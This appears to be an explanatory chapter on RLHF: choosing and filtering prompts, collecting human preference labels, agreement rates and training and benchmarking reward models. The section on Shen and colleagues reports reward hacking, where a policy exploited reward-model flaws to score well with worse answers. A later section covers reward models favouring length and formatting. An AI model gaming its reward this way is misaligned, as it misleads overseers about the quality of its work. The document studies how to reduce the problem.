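Simply adding prompts to reinforcement learning often achieves little. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added five million new prompts to an existing set of one million at ByteDance. The new prompts covered mathematics, coding, creative writing and other tasks, but performance did not improve. It peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

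An earlier, smaller study had found much the same. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model with more than 200,000 prompts. Its scores on mathematics and coding tests rose quickly and then levelled off, even though the reward kept climbing.

More prompts were clearly useful for training the reward model. Hou and colleagues had 11,000 mathematics questions and varied both the number of questions and the number of solutions to each. For example, a set of 55,000 examples could contain five solutions to every question or 40 solutions to an eighth of the questions. Among sets of equal size, those with more questions produced reward models that were better at picking correct answers. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may not fully apply to human preferences. They recommend prompts that are as numerous and varied as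 possible for the reward model, and a moderate number of good ones for the policy.

Shen and colleagues investigated why their five million new prompts had not helped. Their reward model compared each answer with a reference answer and gave 0.5 when the two were equally good. The policy's answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which should have meant that they were better than the references. When the team read the answers, they found that many were worse and had scored well only because the policy had exploited flaws in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking.

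The team therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, where the policy still had something to learn and had found fewer flaws in the reward to exploit. Typical scores differ between subjects, so the team adjusted for subject before selecting to keep the filter from favoring whichever subject scored lowest. It also trained on code and mathematics first, because tests and known answers make those rewards harder to exploit.

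Together, the two changes raised the score of the larger of two models, with about 150 billion parameters, from 34.0 to 35.4 on the harder of two automatic test sets. The selection alone raised it to 35.1. Human evaluators' overall score rose from 64.4 to 67.6, though of the five skills they rated, only science and mathematics showed a statistically significant gain. These gains are modest, but they required only half a million new prompts, whereas using five million had produced no gain. On the smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made results worse.

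### Dropping prompts that teach nothing

Difficulty also affects whether the model can learn from a prompt. Many current systems sample a group of answers to each prompt and compare each answer's reward with the group's average. If six of eight answers are right and earn 1, and two are wrong and earn 0, the average is 0.75, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the rewards don't show which answers to make more likely.

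*Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the probability of such a tie. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability *p*, and the group has *G* answers, it is

P(all rewards equal) = *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

With eight answers, ties occur less than 1% of the time when *p* is 0.5, about 43% of the time when it is 0.9 and 92% of the time when it is 0.99. Very hard prompts are as wasteful as very easy ones. Both kinds can also leave the KL penalty as the main influence on training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. Training on them mostly held the policy near the reference model.

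The *Olmo 3* team sampled eight answers to each prompt before training its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and dropped prompts with more than five correct answers. A policy changes as it learns, so the filter in *ReNCE* (2026) checks prompts throughout training. It skips prompts that the policy always fails or gets right more than half the time, but may try them again later. It permanently removes prompts with a success rate above 80%. This worked better than removing only prompts whose answers all scored the same.

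A reward model gives finer scores than right or wrong, so exact ties are rare. Developers can instead measure how much the scores for one prompt vary. *MMR1* (2025) proves, for a simple form of reinforcement learning, that the expected gain in reward from a prompt has a lower bound proportional to this variance. But variance can come from trivial differences. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026), which describes training a model to convert documents into structured data, reports checking whether scores varied because some answers captured the document more accurately or only because some had broken formatting.

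Filtering may save computation without improving the final model. In *Prompt replay* (2026), reusing the most informative prompts made accuracy rise faster, but the ordinary method eventually caught up. Filtering can also make the training set less diverse, because more prompts produce ties and drop out as the policy improves. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) addresses this by sampling more varied answers to the neglected prompts. Most of this work uses mathematics problems. In a set with many kinds of prompts, a single difficulty threshold could remove nearly all of an easy category, so developers should check the mix of categories again after filtering.

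Prompts can also be poor training material because people disagree about the answers. Apple found that its graders' preferences differed on about 20–30% of its preference data, usually where prompts were subjective, difficult or obscure. It trained a separate reward model to estimate how consistent the judgments on each prompt would be, then grouped prompts with similar meanings and chose those with the highest estimated consistency from each group. Compared with Apple's previous text-only prompt set, the new one raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by 7% and human satisfaction by 1.3–2.0%, depending on the region. Choosing within groups also helps to keep a wide range of subjects, because filtering the whole set together could have removed most of the difficult and obscure ones.

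## Collecting human judgments

A model writes several answers to each prompt, and people judge them. Lambert recommends taking the answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each model family has its own writing style. OpenAI's labelers mostly compared answers from its SFT models, along with some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

### What a labeler does

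The labeler first reads the prompt and works out what the user wanted. This is easy for "Write a story about a wise frog", but Ouyang and colleagues also describe indirect prompts, such as several movie reviews marked positive or negative followed by an unmarked one that the user wants classified. Because the labelers had not written the customers' prompts, they could misread them. They marked about 8% of the comparison prompts used in training as ambiguous and skipped any whose task was very unclear.

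Next, the labeler reads each answer separately, gives it an overall score from 1 to 7, and answers yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gives harmful advice. The labeler then ranks all the answers from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality and left tied pairs out of reward-model training.

Labelers use written guidelines to settle cases that come up repeatedly. OpenAI told its labelers that "football" need not mean American football. A reply to a user's email should not include an invented excuse for missing a meeting, but a letter to Socrates can include invented details. Even in the final evaluations, where truthfulness and harmlessness came first, labelers could favor an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless. This exception did not apply in high-stakes areas such as medical advice, legal advice or therapy.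 Labelers could therefore prefer a useful travel plan with the wrong date for a castle to a vague plan with no errors, but they could not excuse a slightly wrong drug dose because the rest of the answer was useful.

OpenAI revised its instructions during the project when labelers found them confusing. It also stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because labelers had to guess how someone might use the text. Labelers follow different rules before and after such a change, so a developer should record which version of the instructions they used for each judgment.

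### Forms of feedback

One way to compare forms of feedback from judges is by how much information each can carry. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, point out that a single comparison gives at most one bit, which is why reward models need so many comparisons.

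| Form | What the judge records | Most information | Cost and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | The better of two answers | 1 bit | Quick, but a slight preference looks the same as a strong one |
| Ranking | The order of several answers | 4.6 bits for four answers, 18.5 for nine | Slower, with many close calls in a long list |
| Rating | A score from 1 to 7 for one answer | 2.8 bits | Quick, but people use the scale differently |
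| Scores by criterion | Separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and tone | Grows with the number of criteria | Slow, and vague criteria add noise |
| Written critique | Reasons for a judgment | No fixed limit | Slowest, and hard to turn into a number |
| User thumbs | Approval or disapproval of one answer | 1 bit | Nearly free, but the reason is unknown |

Developers usually train on comparisons and keep ratings as supporting information, according to Lambert. A comparison can record the strength of a preference. A five-point scale might run from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the rater must choose. Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its early work but kept only the winner for training the reward model.

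Written reasons can expose mistakes that a choice alone would not reveal. If a labeler writes "I chose B because it gives the right date," someone can check the date. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected reasons for 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment, a public dataset with judges in five countries.

Rankings are efficient because each one yields many pairs. Ranking *K* answers produces *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, because each answer pairs with *K* − 1 others and *K*(*K* − 1) counts every pair twice. Ranking nine answers gives 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs. The labeler reads only nine answers, whereas comparing the 36 pairs separately would mean reading 72.

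The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers are not independent judgments, however. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, the ranking also puts A above C, so the third pair adds no information. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most log₂(362,880) ≈ 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could carry. A labeler who overlooks a false claim in one answer may also misjudge all eight pairs that include that answer.

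When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on the same answers repeatedly and overfitted after a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from each prompt together solved the problem. Because pairs from the same prompt repeat the same answers, the number of prompts is a better guide than the number of pairs for a developer who wants to cover more subjects.

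The layout of the task and the style of the answers can also influence a judge's choice. Lambert shows two ChatGPT answers so alike that choosing one over the other would be weak evidence of better quality. Judges may give too much weight to an answer's opening, length or formatting, even if the guidelines never mention them.

### Who judges, and what it costs

OpenAI screened applicants for its labeling team. It checked how often they agreed with its researchers on which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. Applicants also wrote answers to delicate prompts and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. OpenAI then trained the people it hired and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

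Selecting labelers who agree with the researchers makes labels more consistent but can narrow the range of views. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each.

None of these checks tested professional knowledge, which labelers need to judge legal answers and code as much as drug doses. For a legal answer, the labeler has to find out which country's law applies and whether the cited cases exist. Code may look correct but fail on an empty file, so the labeler should run it on inputs the user did not mention.

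Expert time is expensive. Zhang and colleagues paid their judges between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country. At those rates, a ten-minute comparison costs between $4.67 and $15 in pay alone. Lambert puts the price of one piece of human preference data at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, compared with less than $0.01 for a judgment from an AI model.

Most developers buy labels through specialist companies, which have a limited supply of qualified people. Lambert reports that these companies favor customers with large budgets or well-known names, and that buyers must book work on mathematics and coding weeks ahead. He describes a contract of about $500,000, which he calls small, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than the later ones, because both sides are still working out what the instructions mean. If the training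 system isn't ready when the labels arrive, they can become outdated, because the model that wrote the answers has since changed.

Human comparisons cost at least a hundred times as much as AI ones, so many teams use AI judges for most comparisons. Lambert cites research that got the best results by sending difficult cases to people and the rest to a model. He adds that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

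### What agreement rates reveal

Two labelers who compare the same answers often prefer different ones. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Researchers on the earlier Reddit summarization project agreed about 73% of the time, so even people who design a task may disagree on about a quarter of the comparisons.

OpenAI's held-out labelers produced no training data and took no screening test. They preferred InstructGPT about as often as the training labelers did. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign here that screening raised agreement.

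In another test, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices they had trained on. Most of what the models had learned therefore applied to other labelers, although OpenAI had recruited all of them through the same two companies.

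Agreement rates also limit how well any reward model can predict an individual's choices. Suppose that in every comparison, each labeler independently makes the more popular choice with probability *q*. Two labelers agree if both make that choice or neither does:

P(agreement) = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

An agreement rate of 72.6% gives a *q* of about 0.84, so a reward model that always predicted the more popular choice would match a single labeler about 84% of the time.

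But some comparisons are harder than others. At the other extreme, labelers might all agree on 45% of comparisons and choose at random on the other 55%. Random choices match half the time, so labelers would still agree with each other about 72.6% of the time, but even the best possible reward model would match a labeler only that often. The true ceiling is between 73% and 84%. InstructGPT's reward models, at 72.4%, were already close to the bottom of that range.

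Extra labels help if every comparison is equally hard, because a vote among three labelers then finds the more popular choice about 93% of the time. They don't help if labelers are choosing at random, because the vote is then random too. A developer can find out which case is closer to the truth by having ten people label each comparison in a sample. Splits of eight to two suggest occasional mistakes or a minority view, while many even splits suggest that the answers are equally good or that people want different things.

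The developer can then separate error from real disagreement by showing labelers evidence they may have missed. Someone who chose a summary without noticing an invented date will usually change their mind when they see the source, but someone who prefers a blunt answer to a gentle one probably won't. Asking the same person again a week later also helps, because people are less likely to repeat a careless choice than a settled preference.

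Labelers with the same gap in their knowledge tend to make the same mistake, so high agreement between them does not prove that their labels are right. In specialist fields, the developer should also compare some labels with those of an expert who has checked the facts.

### Disagreement between groups

Some disagreements between people persist even after they have checked the facts. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recorded 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, focusing on values and controversial issues. It linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The paper uses three case studies to argue that developers should choose carefully whose feedback they use. But only one person judged the responses to each prompt, so it is hard to tell whether two people disagreed or had asked about different things.

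Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by showing many people the same prompts. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each: a model's default answer, a balanced answer, and two answers that expressed opposite values. For example, if the prompt came from someone struggling with a loss, one answer might offer comfort based on religious faith and another might give secular advice about healing.

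The average preference in each country was close to the balanced answer. But many people in every country favored each combination of values, so country is a poor predictor of which answer a person will want. Because the answers were written to differ in these values, the survey shows what people choose when they have a clear alternative. It does not measure how often such differences matter in ordinary use.

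Language models rarely offer those alternatives by default. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers to a prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values, so a judge who preferred such an answer would usually have had no chance to choose it. Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. In experiments with an AI judge, models fine-tuned on the more varied answers learned the intended values better, with win rates of about 70–90% instead of close to 50%.

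The team then used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. The choice of answers and judges may affect other biases too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found almost no preference in this dataset for answers that agree with the user.

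For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to questions on which reasonable people might differ. It compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, a document on how its assistants should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Because the model had itself been trained on human preferences, the 80% agreement is not independent evidence that people endorse the Model Spec.

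The same participants also rated and wrote criteria for a good answer. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used these criteria in *CoVal* to find out why people disagreed. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted an answer with no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. No answer can fully satisfy both groups, and more fact-checking will not settle which group is right.

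### Whether to average

Averaging people's judgments is convenient because a public assistant needs some default behavior, and individual errors tend to cancel out. Averaged judgments are also easier to predict. Hitzig and colleagues reduced the criteria for each prompt to at most four compatible ones and tested them on new answers. Individuals preferred the answer that met more of the criteria a little over 60% of the time, but scoring answers this way matched the crowd's average order for about 76% of pairs.

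Favoring the majority's answer disadvantages everyone else. Suppose 60% of users want answer A and 40% want answer B. Always giving A satisfies 60%, while giving each answer in proportion to its support satisfies only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If the same 40% hold the minority view on many subjects, always giving the majority's answer will disappoint them repeatedly, even though the overall win rate looks good. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that their reduced list often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

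An assistant that adapts to each user's preferences could satisfy everyone in this example, but training one requires many judgments per person and a record of who made them. A developer who stores only the winning answer cannot train one. Averaging is also a poor way to settle facts. If nine people without medical training prefer one dose and a pharmacist prefers another, the developer should check the pharmacist's reasons before counting votes.

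### Choosing which comparisons to label

Paying people to compare two answers is wasteful if the result is obvious in advance. When a reward model correctly gives one answer a 90% chance of winning, the judge's choice provides only about 0.47 bits of information on average. Active learning uses the current model to find pairs whose judgments will be more informative.

One method trains several reward models and looks for pairs of answers on which they disagree. If every model gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, the judge's choice cannot show which model is better. If half of the models give the first answer a 95% chance and the other half give it 5%, the choice provides about 0.71 bits of information, because it strongly favors one half over the other. Zhou and Biyik used this measure, called information gain, to choose comparisons in simulated control tasks.

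Choosing the most uncertain pairs worked less well for language models in a larger experiment. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer each prompt. A group of small reward models estimated each answer's score and how uncertain that score was. A selection rule picked two answers, an AI judge compared them, and the reward models learned from the result before the next batch.

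The team's own two rules are meant to find pairs of answers with a large difference in quality. The first picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, measured from the top of one answer's likely range to the bottom of the other's. For estimates of 3 ± 1 and 0 ± 1, that gap is 4 − (−1) = 5. The second draws a random score from each answer's likely range and pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

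The table shows improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The first results column averages four tests of models fine-tuned directly on the chosen pairs with DPO, and the second gives results from a test of separately trained reward models.

| How the pairs were chosen | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
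| Widest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Highest and lowest random draws | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by either of the team's rules produced better models than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. Much of the gain was on AlpacaEval, which itself relies on an AI judge. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full dataset. Standard RLHF depends on a reward model, so its developers should expect a reduction closer to the smaller one.

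Always comparing answers from the same two Qwen models produced the best fine-tuned model but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to the lack of variety in the answers. A reward model has to score many kinds of answer during reinforcement learning, so the comparisons used to train it need to include many kinds.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite, asking about near-ties because they are the most ambiguous, and offers a theoretical guarantee on the number of labels required. Near-ties can help locate the exact boundary between better and worse answers, but human judges are also most likely to contradict one another on them. The experiment with 30 models used an AI judge throughout, so it did not measure how human inconsistency would affect either strategy. A developer can test both on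 a small budget, and should also label some pairs chosen at random, because agreement measured only on unusually easy or hard pairs gives a misleading estimate of how reliable the labels are overall.

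## Training the reward model

The reward model turns the labelers' comparisons into a score for any prompt and answer. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the language model writes three answers:

- Answer A is right and concise: "Canberra."
- Answer B is right but rambling. It reaches Canberra after several sentences about Sydney and Melbourne.
- Answer C is confidently wrong: "The capital of Australia is Sydney."

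After training on sensible comparisons, a reward model might give A a score of 2, B a score of 1 and C a score of 0.

### From choices to scores

Labelers never write down these scores. They only choose between answers, so training needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a positive strength *s* and assumes that an answer's chance of winning equals its share of the combined strength:

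P(A preferred to B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

An answer three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three comparisons out of four. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so the reward model's score *r* represents the logarithm of the strength, and *s* = e^*r*. Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom by e^(*r*(A)) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

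The function 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) is the sigmoid, written σ(*z*). It turns any gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C therefore predict that labelers will choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73%, and A over C 88%.

The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same predictions. Labelers compare only answers to the same prompt, so their choices cannot show whether a 2 for a geography answer is as good as a 2 for a poem. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores so that the labelers' own example answers averaged 0. Multiplying the scores does change the gaps, and doubling them would raise the predicted preference for A over B from 73% to 88%.

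### The loss for one comparison

Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

loss = −ln σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

The table shows this calculation for two labelers who compared A with C. The first labeler's choice agrees with the scores, while the second labeler believed the confidently stated mistake.

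| Labeler's choice | Gap, chosen minus rejected | Predicted probability | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| C over A | −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which equals 1 minus the predicted probability and determines how strongly the pair changes the two scores. The second labeler's choice pushes C's score up and A's down about seven times as hard as the first labeler's choice pushes them the other way. One mistaken judgment can therefore outweigh several correct ones that the model already predicts well.

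When many labelers compare the same two answers, their disagreement limits the gap between the answers' reward scores. If 73 out of 100 people choose A over B, the average loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.58 at a gap of 1 and 0.86 at a gap of 3. The loss is lowest near a gap of 1, where the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler chooses A. But if the data contains only one judgment of a pair, a larger gap in favor of the chosen answer always reduces the loss, so training repeatedly on the same pairs can make the model overconfident.

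For this reason, most developers train on each comparison only once, according to Lambert. But in *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models using various combinations of starting model and data, and eight of their best eighteen had gone through the data twice.

Developers can also account for how strongly a labeler prefers one response. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap between the two scores before calculating the loss, with a larger margin for a clearer preference. If a labeler strongly preferred A to C and the margin was 1, the effective gap would fall from 2 to 1 and the loss would rise from 0.13 to 0.31, so training would keep pushing the scores apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements from it were diminishing.

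Another variant assigns a probability to a whole ranking at once. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the answers and then the best of those left. If answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, A comes first with probability e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 67%, and B then beats C with probability 73%. The full order A, B, C therefore has a probability of 49%. With only two answers, this method is the same as Bradley-Terry.

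### One number instead of the next token

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, often the one that has just been through supervised fine-tuning. At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers that represents the text so far, and its final layer turns that list into a score for every token that could come next. The developer replaces this layer with one that computes a single weighted sum of the numbers in the list. The new model processes the prompt and the complete answer, and the sum at the last token is the reward.

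This design keeps most of what the language model learned in pretraining, including any facts about Canberra, so the model only has to learn from the comparisons which features of an answer people prefer. It also takes little compute. For a ranking of nine answers, the model processes each answer once, and subtracting the scores gives the gaps for all 36 pairs.

The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT policy. This saved a lot of computation, and they had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

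### What accuracy can and cannot measure

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it gives a higher score to the answer people chose. InstructGPT's reward model did this 72.4% of the time for labelers whose choices were in its training data and 69.6% of the time for other labelers. Because labelers often disagree with each other, even a good reward model can't match all of their choices.

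If the model's predictions for the three answers about Australia were exactly right, it would match the labelers in 73% of comparisons between A and B, 73% between B and C, and 88% between A and C, for an average of 78%. To do better, it would have to predict which labelers would make a mistake or had unusual taste.

A perfect score on the training data would be a bad sign, because the reward model could reach it only by memorizing the mistakes in the data. For example, it might treat incidental wording in one prompt as a reason to score "Sydney" above "Canberra", and then repeat the error on similar prompts.

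Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 rank the answers the same way as 2, 1 and 0, but they predict only a 52% preference for A over B. The loss on comparisons kept out of training reflects this difference, so developers should report both loss and accuracy.

### Unfamiliar prompts and answers

A reward model can fail when either the prompt or the answer is unlike those in its training data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested both cases in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. For unfamiliar prompts, they trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. For unfamiliar answers, they kept the same kind of prompt but used new answers from a different language model. They also tested reward models on datasets from other sources, where both the prompts and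 the answers changed.

Accuracy fell on unfamiliar data, but it fell less for separate reward models than for policies trained with DPO and then used as scorers. On familiar data the two were about equal, and the separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On datasets from other sources, it was more accurate in over 90%. Policies trained on its scores also did better. After two further rounds of training, their win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9%, compared with 11.1% for policies trained on the DPO scorer's scores.

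Unfamiliar answers are hard to avoid because the policy keeps changing during reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how much the source of the training answers matters. They trained several reward models, varying the share of prompts whose answers came from the policy rather than from the public UltraFeedback dataset. They used an existing reward model instead of human judges to pick the better answer.

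| Training prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model in the bottom row would score best on public data, but it was the worst at judging the answers it would have to score in training. Using the policy's answers for half the prompts recovered most of the lost performance, with almost no drop on UltraFeedback. This is a strong reason to collect at least some comparisons from the current policy, and to collect more after it has changed.

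### Length, formatting and other shortcuts

Longer answers are often more thorough, so labelers tend to choose them. A neural network can also detect length, headings and bullet points much more easily than factual errors. The reward model may therefore learn to give answers higher scores just for having these features. If headings and extra length added 1.5 points, B would score 2.5 and beat A. A long version of C with headings would score 1.5 and beat a plain version of B, even though C names the wrong city.

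RM-Bench is a public test of this weakness. According to *RightDiff* (2026), it includes deliberately inserted errors and superficially polished answers, so a reward model does well only if it scores substance above style. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary reward model with 4 billion parameters was right on 86.7% of RM-Bench's easy pairs but only 61.6% of the hard ones, where style is most misleading.

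Developers can reduce the bias by changing the data. They can balance the comparisons so that the longer answer wins about half the time. Lee and colleagues instead looked for comparisons that a model could get right without using the meaning of the text. They measured 220 simple features of each prompt and answer, trained small networks to predict the preferred answer from those features alone, and discarded the 40% of comparisons that the networks predicted best, leaving 48,000 of the original 80,000. The drawback is that some comparisons are easy to predict for legitimate reasons, and the filter discards those too.

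Malik and colleagues found that training on two public collections of comparisons gave better average performance than training on either alone, whichever language model they started from. The collection from Skywork improved the scoring of safety and relevance, while the one from the Tulu project improved the scoring of factual accuracy. For mathematics, the starting model mattered more than the comparisons. Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was already strong at mathematics, beat some that were ten times as large.

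### Several scores for one answer

A single score doesn't show how reliable it is. Developers can check by training an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their random starting point or training data. If three models give an answer scores of 0, 0 and 3, the spread suggests that the scores may be unreliable. The developer can use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty from the average that grows with the spread, so that an answer earns a high reward only if the models consistently score it highly.

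Training several large models takes a lot of compute. Zhou and Biyik developed a method that needs less. It tracks the uncertainty in a small set of adjustments to one network, then samples as many versions of the network as needed. They tested it on simulated control tasks, not language. No method of this kind detects an error that all the models share. If every labeler favored long answers, for example, every reward model in the group would probably learn to favor them too.

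The spread of scores can also represent real disagreement between people. If half of the judges rate an answer 0 and the other half rate it 4, the average is 2, the same as for an answer that everyone finds mediocre. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, found that such disagreement is common, with about 24% of answers receiving both low and high ratings in a dataset where several people had rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4.

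One reward model replaces the usual output layer with a small network that starts from random noise and refines it into a set of scores. One version gives separate scores for 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. Each run can produce different scores, so running the network 32 times shows how widely the plausible scores vary. The scores were more likely to form separate clusters when people had disagreed about the answer.

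This model averaged 66.2% across a group of reward-model tests, compared with 62.3% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. More than half of the advantage came from one test, and the ordinary model was slightly ahead on RewardBench 2. The spread of scores was more useful for deciding when to trust the model. On tests with correct answers, leaving out the 30% of decisions that were most uncertain raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points. A developer could send those decisions to human judges.

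### Reward models that reason before scoring

Some reward models write an evaluation before giving a verdict. The simplest kind is a general language model with instructions for judging. Lambert reproduces an early example, with instructions to explain the comparison and ignore the length and order of the answers. Such instructions do not fully work. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal answers, presents each pair in both orders and averages the results.

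Written reasoning should help most when a quick reading is not enough. To judge a proof, for example, a model can work through the steps and find the one that fails. However, reasoning takes more computation, because the model may write thousands of tokens about an answer that an ordinary reward model would read once. Its scores are also coarser, since a verdict such as "7 out of 10" carries less information than an unrestricted number.

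Lee and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both. In their system, LatentRM, one model writes criteria and an evaluation of each answer. A second model reads the evaluation and the answers, then gives the answers numerical scores. Training rewards the first model when its evaluation makes the second model assign a higher probability to the correct human ranking. Training therefore favors evaluations that help with scoring, even if their written verdicts are wrong.

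The team compared four designs, each with the same starting model and data. The first results column gives the rank correlation on familiar data, where 1 means the correct order and −1 the reverse. The other two columns give accuracy on unfamiliar tests. PPE Correctness contains difficult questions with checkable answers.

| Reward model | Familiar data | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
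| Ordinary, score only | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Written reasoning and verdict | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Both, trained with separate goals | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

The ordinary model fitted familiar data better than the reasoning model but did worse on RM-Bench. LatentRM was right on 81.3% of the hard pairs in RM-Bench, about 20 percentage points more than the ordinary model, so the reasoning greatly reduced the effect of style. On PPE Correctness, however, written reasoning alone did not help. The large improvement there came from combining reasoning with a numerical score, and LatentRM's way of training the two added little.

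The policies trained with these reward models showed a similar pattern. An AI judge, with a correction for length, preferred the LatentRM policy to the ordinary reward model's policy 58.5% of the time and to the reasoning model's policy 51.5% of the time. The LatentRM policy also wrote the shortest answers. But LatentRM was worse than the ordinary reward model at ranking answers to safety prompts. The team suspects that general conversation and mathematics, which made up 70% of the training data, crowded out rarer subjects. Each method was trained only once, so the small differences may be due to chance.

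### What the benchmarks test

The first widely used public test of reward models, in which they choose between two answers, was RewardBench, released in 2024. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on it as close to saturation. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork removed 4,957 comparisons from its training dataset because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

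RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In most categories the reward model must pick one right answer from four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Many models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original test. The table compares the best model in the 2025 paper, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used as a judge.

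| Category | What a good answer does | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Avoids invented facts and other errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | Obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | Reaches the correct result | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | Helps or refuses as appropriate | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | Stays on the subject of the question | 98.4 | 80.5 |
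| Ties | Is one of several equally correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

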